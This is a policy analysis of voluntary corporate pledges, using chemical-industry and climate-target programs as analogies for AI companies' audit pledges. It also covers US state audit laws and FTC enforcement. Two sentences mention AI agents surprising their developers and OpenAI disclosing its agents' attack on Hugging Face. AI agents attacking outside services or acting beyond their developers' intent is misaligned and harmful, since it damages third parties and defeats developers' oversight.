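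A pledge can also reduce the regulatory scrutiny that helps make companies keep it. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections than other chemical companies, and possibly more lenient ones. They focused on planned inspections because recent accidents or complaints don't trigger them. Members' overall chance of being inspected didn't fall, but they received less total attention from regulators. Given the evidence about members' pollution, it was probably a mistake to give them less attention, even though it's reasonable for inspectors with limited budgets to prioritize companies that have made no pledge.

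### Registering an intention to set a climate target

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a nonprofit that checks whether companies' plans to cut greenhouse gases are consistent with the Paris Agreement. A company can join before it has a plan. Under SBTi's policy, quoted in Just Food's *JBS struck off SBTi climate commitment register*, such a company indicates that it "will work to set" a target. This pledge is very close to an intent-to-be-audited commitment.

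*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) describes the four steps in the table below. The third column shows what each step might look like for an AI audit.

| Step | Climate target | Possible equivalent for an AI audit | Can the public see the climate step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company commits to setting a target | The company promises an audit | Yes |
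| 2 | It submits a target within 24 months | It submits an audit plan that names the auditor, scope and dates | No |
| 3 | SBTi comments and may ask for changes | An independent body comments and may ask for changes | No |
| 4 | SBTi approves the target and lists it | The body approves the plan and publishes it | Yes |

The four steps only turn a vague promise into a specific one. A company can complete them without cutting any emissions, just as an AI company could have a plan approved without having been audited. The AI industry has no body that could do the work in steps 3 and 4.

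According to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*, the 24 months begin when SBTi receives the commitment or finalizes the relevant standard. This rule sets a deadline without making companies late for a standard that doesn't exist yet. An AI company could likewise promise a simpler audit by a fixed date and a fuller one within a year of an independent body publishing criteria.

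### How many companies followed through

The clearest count is of companies that pledged to set a net-zero target, which means cutting emissions as far as possible and balancing out the rest. According to Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies*, 239 of 590 such companies failed to submit a plan in time, while the other 351 (59%) met the deadline. Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024) describes the four companies in its headline as among the best known of those that failed.

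Other counts give different answers because they measure other things.

- edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* reports that 84% of the companies in the same review had set a target or were having one validated. This includes targets for the next few years, which are easier than net zero. Nearly 60% of the 239 companies had one of these.
- In August 2023, S&P Global reported that 3,239 of the 5,734 companies that had made any commitment had set a target. That is 56%, but many of the rest still had time left.
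- An article on InvestMacro looks at 500 early participants and counts 94, or 19%, whose commitments ended after SBTi tightened its criteria.

If a company registers an intention and has two years to submit a plan, a reasonable starting estimate is that it has about a 60% chance of doing so for a difficult target, and a higher chance for an easier one. AI companies did about as well with the Seoul commitments: nine of the 16 original signatories published a full safety framework roughly on time. Both figures measure whether companies produced a document, and neither is adjusted for a selection effect.

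Some of the companies that missed the deadline had an excuse. When SBTi removed the 239 pledges, banks and fossil fuel producers were still waiting for its guidance on setting targets in their industries. Others disagreed with SBTi's methods. JBS, a Brazilian meat company whose 2021 commitment was also removed, told Just Food that it was still "in the process of setting" targets.

### Removing companies in public

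Until early 2023, SBTi quietly deleted companies that missed their deadlines, so its website listed only companies that were on schedule or finished. Kaspereit recovered the missing names from monthly copies of the site in the Internet Archive. He found that researchers who relied on the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years.

Survivorship bias makes any voluntary program look better than it is. It could affect the record of AI pledges too, if companies delete old promises or overwrite their safety frameworks. Keeping dated copies of every pledge would prevent this and cost almost nothing.

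SBTi changed its policy on January 31, 2023. Companies that missed the deadline would now stay on the list with the label "Commitment Removed", according to SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023). Those with older commitments had six months to catch up. SBTi extended the labels to net-zero pledges in March 2024, which brought the 239 companies to public attention.

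Trellis later found that only 17 of the 239 publicly labeled companies (7%) had since had a net-zero target validated. Some of the others were working with different guidelines, and most of those without targets declined to comment. But the label may do more good before the deadline than after it, by persuading companies to submit on time. Researchers could test this by comparing how many companies submitted on time before and after the policy changed. Kaspereit built his dataset partly to help researchers answer such questions.

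The United Nations Global Compact also expels companies publicly. Its members endorse principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, and promise to report on their progress every year. The Compact expels those that repeatedly fail to report, but a company can stay in by reporting very little progress. An AI accord that expelled only the signatories that didn't report would also let companies stay in while making very little progress.

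### Whether the targets cut emissions

A company that sets a climate target has made a better promise, but it has not yet shown that it will keep it. Kaspereit reviewed 20 studies that use data from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), and the ones that measured emissions reached conflicting results.

Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies reduced their emissions slightly after committing, and that those that committed tended to have lower emissions to begin with, whereas the dirtier companies joined Responsible Care. Gehrke and colleagues found that companies with a target had emissions 4–15% lower. Giesekam and colleagues found that most individual targets were on track, but just under half of the companies were behind on at least one.

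In the study most relevant to audits, Berg and colleagues found no evidence that companies with targets reduced their future emissions, once they accounted for whether companies paid for outside assurance of their emissions data. Companies that obtained assurance reduced their carbon intensity by 3.3%. This suggests that assurance mattered more than targets. But the study is a working paper, its data have survivorship bias, and companies that pay for assurance may simply be more serious about their emissions.

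Freiberg and colleagues addressed selection by comparing targets within the same company, some that followed the scientific standard and some that didn't. AI researchers could use the same approach. Targets became harder when companies adopted the standard, so the companies weren't just relabeling old ones. The study also found a selection effect, since companies with a record of meeting ambitious targets were more likely to adopt the standard.

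### What carries over to AI companies

There are far fewer AI companies than chemical companies, so even a perfect correlation between pledges and later conduct could be due to chance. Suppose three of six developers pledge to be audited, and later those three are audited and the others aren't. If three of the six had been picked for audits at random, they would have been the same three one time in 20. The result also wouldn't rule out a selection effect, in which the companies that pledged were already more likely to be audited.

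Instrumental variables won't help much either. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could base theirs on a chemical company's other plants, but an AI developer usually makes most of its safety decisions in one place. Comparisons within a company are more promising. If a developer pledged outside testing for cyberattacks but not for another risk, researchers could check whether its testing for cyberattacks improved faster than its testing for the other risk. They would still need the company's earlier plans to rule out the possibility that it pledged testing it already planned to improve.

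Pledges may work better when fewer companies make them, however. King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's program, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The nuclear program had fewer members, less economic competition between them, and a government regulator that could shut down a reactor. In one case, the industry's association passed its assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown. The AI industry also has few companies, but it lacks the other two advantages.

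AI products also change much faster than chemical plants. King and Lenox needed ten years of data to judge Responsible Care, and SBTi gives companies two years just to submit a plan. A two-year deadline for Anthropic's and OpenAI's September 2026 promises would fall in September 2028, after several more generations of models. An audit deadline for AI should therefore be months away, even if that makes the first audit less thorough.

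Measurement is probably the biggest difference between AI and the chemical industry. Everything researchers know about pollution under Responsible Care comes from emissions reports that the law required from both members and non-members. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. There is no agreed way to measure how well a company guards its model weights or how carefully it decides whether to release a model.

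Incidents may be the easiest to count, as they were in the chemical industry, if companies have to report them on the same terms, but counting them would miss other failures. Responsible Care members seem to have had fewer accidents without polluting less. An AI company could similarly prevent the break-ins that make headlines while neglecting the records and internal controls that only an auditor would see.

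## Do voluntary pledges lead to audit laws or delay them?

Compulsory reporting let researchers judge Responsible Care. AI companies' pledges might bring comparable laws closer, or they might delay them.

On an optimistic view, pledges make laws easier to pass. Companies write safety frameworks and hire people to run them, so legislators can copy existing text, and companies can't easily call it unworkable. On a pessimistic view, pledges make a law look unnecessary, and lobbyists can cite them against any new bill.

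Both stories predict that any eventual law will look a lot like the pledges. In the first, the pledges gave legislators a starting point, and in the second, they persuaded legislators to ask for nothing more. Other evidence would do more to separate the stories:

- whether the law requires anything that the signatories weren't already doing
- whether signatories support bills that would bind them, or cite their pledges as a reason to reject those bills
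- whether legislators who drop a requirement say that a pledge has made it unnecessary
- whether states legislate sooner on subjects that pledges cover than on subjects they don't

### Safety frameworks become law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

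Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, argued in a California State Senate press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", and the bill's wording supports him. The right-hand column below draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| Earlier pledge | Closest requirement in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| White House, 2023: protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and staff | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" |
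| White House, 2023: report on major new models | Publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments |
| Seoul, 2024: set thresholds for severe risks | Describe the thresholds and the safeguards that go with them |
| Seoul, 2024: explain "how, if at all," outsiders assess risks | Describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks |
| Seoul, 2024: give reasons for changing the approach | Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change |
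| Seoul, 2024: don't develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't control its risks | None, unless the company writes such a rule into its own framework |

This is fairly good evidence that pledges lead to laws, since a company that ignores its own framework in California now risks a penalty of up to $1 million. However, legislators wrote the promises to publish into law and left out the promise to stop. Companies had been similarly selective in following the pledges.

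The bill also drew on expert advice. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 was meant to implement. These included third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. No company had made a comparable public promise of audits that legislators could copy, and the final law doesn't require audits.

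### In Europe, the law came first

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A company can follow the Code to help show that it complies with the Act. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing audit rules, explains that signing gives a company more legal certainty than inventing its own approach but does not conclusively prove compliance.

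The Code goes a step further than the Seoul text on outside assessment. It says a developer's report on its model should include any available results from independent evaluators and independent security reviews, or explain why there are none. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the Code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act itself requires outside audits only for some systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain AI used in regulated products, and not for general-purpose models.

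A company that signs the Code is therefore making a voluntary promise backed by a law that allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, though, and a company that doesn't sign the Code may comply with the Act some other way. The European case gives some support to the view that pledges and laws can reinforce each other, but it doesn't show that the pledges produced the law, since the Code exists because the Act called for it.

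### How California and New York lost their audits

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required each large developer, from January 1, 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The bill's supporters removed this requirement in early September 2025, about four weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

According to the committee's analysis, the cuts were meant to address "opposition concerns", and the audits come first in its list of cuts. It names two opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Three more trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) opposed the bill unless it was amended. The analysis doesn't attribute the removal of the audits to any one of these groups. Anthropic supported the bill, at least by the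 time the audits were gone.

OpenAI was less supportive. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes its complaints that regulation would stifle innovation. During the debate, OpenAI also suggested that California accept voluntary federal testing or adherence to the EU's Code as meeting the state's requirements. This is the best example in the AI record of how voluntary pledges might delay laws, because a company offered voluntary arrangements in place of a separate state duty. But the suggestion concerned safety rules in general, and there is no sign that it led to the removal of the audits.

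New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with an annual independent audit requirement, but sources differ on when the requirement was removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the audit as part of the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) agrees and dates the audit's removal to amendments that she signed on March 27, 2026. *AI Audits* reports that the audit was removed from an earlier draft. In all three accounts, the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 does not require an audit.

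The March amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). California had just removed the audit requirement from SB 53, so the replacement would not have required audits either.

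Lobbying probably helped cause these changes. San Francisco Public Press links the weakening in both states to a multimillion-dollar campaign funded by California technology interests. The American Prospect reports that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the New York bill, and the industry group Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters of the bill also held one. Unnamed sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* said her changes went further than Tech:NYC wanted, so lobbying may not explain all of them. The campaign was also about the whole bill, so it is hard to say how much anyone cared about the audits in particular.

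### Illinois requires an audit

In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first US state law that requires independent safety audits of frontier developers. The table compares it with the two California laws that Newsom signed on September 9. The California terms come from CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduce the final texts.

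| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Large frontier developers, defined as in SB 53 | Anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law | The state agency that designates expert auditors, and those auditors |
| Must an AI company have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Date in the statute | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later | January 1, 2029 | Designation criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
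| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No relationship likely to impair independence; no auditing one's own work | The state must consider conflicts of interest and independence |
| Payment | Can't depend on the audit's result | Reasonable payment allowed | Market rates, which can't depend on the result |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million for each later one | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Loss of designation |

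An Illinois auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish the report and a summary of it. It may redact trade secrets and security information but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why.

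The Illinois law scores about 7 out of 9 on the checklist for audit pledges, twice the 3½ for Anthropic's embedded evaluators. It loses a point because it doesn't require progress reports before the first audit. It loses half a point on access, because it mentions materials but not interviews or direct testing of models, and another half point on criteria.

Illinois's criteria are weak because the auditor mostly checks compliance, including with the law's publication rules, and does not assess whether the company's framework would keep anyone safe. Evidence from chemical companies suggests that such audits may not change much by themselves. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which frontier AI still lacks. Illinois has therefore committed to audits before the methods are mature, much as companies do in early pledges, but its law sets a date and a penalty.

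The penalty is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so a company could skip its first audit and pay a fine no larger than the auditor's bill. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A second violation could cost three times as much, and the attorney general could draw attention to the case, but the fines alone won't force a large developer to comply.

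The act also doesn't define "financial interest." If it means only owning shares or something similar, Accenture could audit Anthropic despite being a major customer. California's broader rule against business relationships that impair independence would make that harder.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports. This counts against the simplest pessimistic view, that companies use voluntary scrutiny to prevent compulsory scrutiny. They may have wanted competitors to face the same duty, or thought the duty was mild enough to accept. Both had already let METR review some of their work, so an annual audit would have been a smaller change for them than for a developer that had never had an outside review.

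Illinois legislators also benefited from a New York draft, which had included requirements for an annual audit, a review of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature before New York abandoned them.

### California regulates the auditors first

AB 1405 and SB 813 set rules for auditors but create no new demand for audits. Since SB 53 doesn't require an audit, a frontier developer could comply with all three California laws and never hire an auditor. Newsom's later executive order may bring some of the dates forward, but it doesn't change that.

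Some of AB 1405's rules would still improve the audits that companies do commission for compliance with state law. The auditor must disclose any material gaps in access or evidence, keep records for 10 years and report whether the company followed the internal safety rules within the audit's scope. An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only stops the individuals who do the work from seeking or accepting a job while the audit is under way, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

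The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for auditing AI, and warned that a register without them would create distrust. TechNet had made a similar argument about compulsory audits two years earlier. The argument has some force, and legislators partly conceded it in the final text, which directs auditors to follow widely recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

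SB 813 is meant to fill this gap. It requires a state agency to bring together engineers from competing AI companies, safety experts and others to help identify standards. The agency must also set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Once designated, these auditors must describe their methods to the legislature every year.

The first version of SB 813 offered developers more in return. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, in a personal injury lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side rebutted this. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. This is a clear improvement, since the original would have given companies a reason to look for the easiest certificate.

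The summer's incidents seem to have helped these laws advance. MLex (2026) linked cases of AI agents surprising their own developers to policymakers' unwillingness to let companies grade themselves. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the outlet that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The push for one national rule

A federal law could require audits nationwide or override the state laws that require them. In 2025, some members of Congress proposed blocking state AI laws for ten years, but Congress dropped the proposal from a larger bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand unless Congress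 or a court blocks them.

On September 9, 2026, the day Newsom signed the two California bills, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This fits the view that pledges lead to audit laws if OpenAI wants every developer to face serious checks, but it fits the view that they delay such laws if the result is a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones. The details of what a company asks for therefore matter more than its general call for national rules.

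Illinois lets a company comply with a federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. Congress could still override the state law without requiring such audits.

So far, the administration has preferred persuasion, including the White House accord. It probably wouldn't have supported a strict federal audit law even without the accord, because it had been trying to restrain state regulation for many months before anyone signed the accord.

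### When breaking a pledge breaks the law

A company can face legal consequences for a voluntary pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against deceptive statements. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

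Suppose a company advertises a paid AI assistant for families with this sentence: "An independent auditor will examine our child-safety practices and publish a report by June 2027." By December 2027, the company has hired no auditor but is still running the advertisement.

This would be a strong case. By December the sentence clearly misleads people, because a parent would assume that the report exists. It may have been misleading from the start if the company had no plan to hire an auditor. The parent's reading is also reasonable, since the sentence gives a date and doesn't suggest that the audit is optional. Parents choosing between assistants would probably care about an audit of child safety, and the FTC normally presumes that an explicit advertising claim is material.

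Small changes to the facts could make the FTC's case much weaker. If the company had honestly planned the audit, announced a delay in May and corrected the advertisement, the FTC would have a harder time showing that anyone was misled. If the company had written that it "plans to work with independent experts as best practices mature", it might have promised too little to deceive anybody. If the promise had appeared only in an essay on AI policy, the company could argue that it had no effect on what customers bought. The test is about customers, so it offers little help to the many people who never used an unsafe model but could be harmed by it.

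The FTC has brought similar cases. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, claimed to recheck every certified company each year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times. It agreed to pay $200,000 in 2014. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook's 2011 settlement over its privacy promises required independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the 2011 order. So a company that breaks an audit pledge could, in principle, be legally required to undergo audits.

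Reuters reported on September 30, 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. The agency best placed to punish deceptive pledges is therefore already examining companies that make pledges, although the inquiry may have little to do with them and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

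Investors have separate rights under securities law. If a company's prospectus falsely claimed that outsiders audited its safety practices every year, people who bought the shares and lost money could sue, generally without having to prove that the company lied on purpose. If the claim were in an ordinary press release, they would have to prove that the company lied or was at least reckless. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "safety is our highest priority". This could matter soon, as Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public.

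Contracts are the most dependable way to hold a company to its pledge, because the parties can decide in advance what happens if an audit is late. A public pledge usually isn't a contract, since nobody gives the company anything in exchange for it. But a hospital that buys an AI system could copy the pledge into the purchase agreement, with the right to cancel and get a refund if the company doesn't keep it.

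State laws on frontier AI can also make a voluntary pledge binding. California requires a company to comply with its own published framework, and Illinois will do so from 2028. If the framework says "we will commission an independent audit every year", the state attorney general can enforce that commitment, but may not be able to if it appears only in a blog post.

When pledges have legal force, precise ones are worth more, but they may also become rarer, because a company's lawyers have a reason to remove dates and write "may" instead of "will". Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish and justify the change.

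### Weighing the two stories

The September 2026 audit pledges can't have produced the Illinois law, because Pritzker had signed it two months earlier. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan had proposed annual audits of AI developers as early as 2025. It is more plausible that the law encouraged the pledges, since companies that expected compulsory audits in 2028 had less to lose by promising some in 2026. But the break-ins that summer probably explain the timing better.

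Earlier pledges are more likely to have influenced the law. Safety frameworks went from a few companies' websites to the Seoul text and then into the laws of three states within about three years. Without those documents, legislators would have had to invent the requirements, and companies could have argued more convincingly that nobody could meet them. Illinois could then require audits partly because its auditors would have a framework to check.

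There is less evidence that pledges delay laws. OpenAI did offer voluntary arrangements as an alternative way to comply in California. But the recorded objections to audit bills are mostly about cost and immature standards, and supporters of SB 53 cut the bill's audit requirement to reduce opposition, not because a company had promised to arrange its own audits. Delay is hard to observe, however, because nobody records the bills that legislators don't write after a pledge reassures them.

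How companies carry out their audit pledges could strengthen or weaken the objection that standards are immature. Trade groups will find it harder to call an audit law premature if Anthropic, OpenAI and the other signatories let auditors try out methods and publish what they learn, and easier if the companies keep saying that the methods aren't ready. Pledges and laws aren't really substitutes, since companies in other industries policed themselves better when regulators were watching.

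The next test is what the companies ask of Congress. A company that sees its pledge as a step towards law should support a national audit duty at least as strict as Illinois'. If it instead backs a federal law that cancels the Illinois audits without replacing them, the case that pledges delay audit laws will look much stronger.
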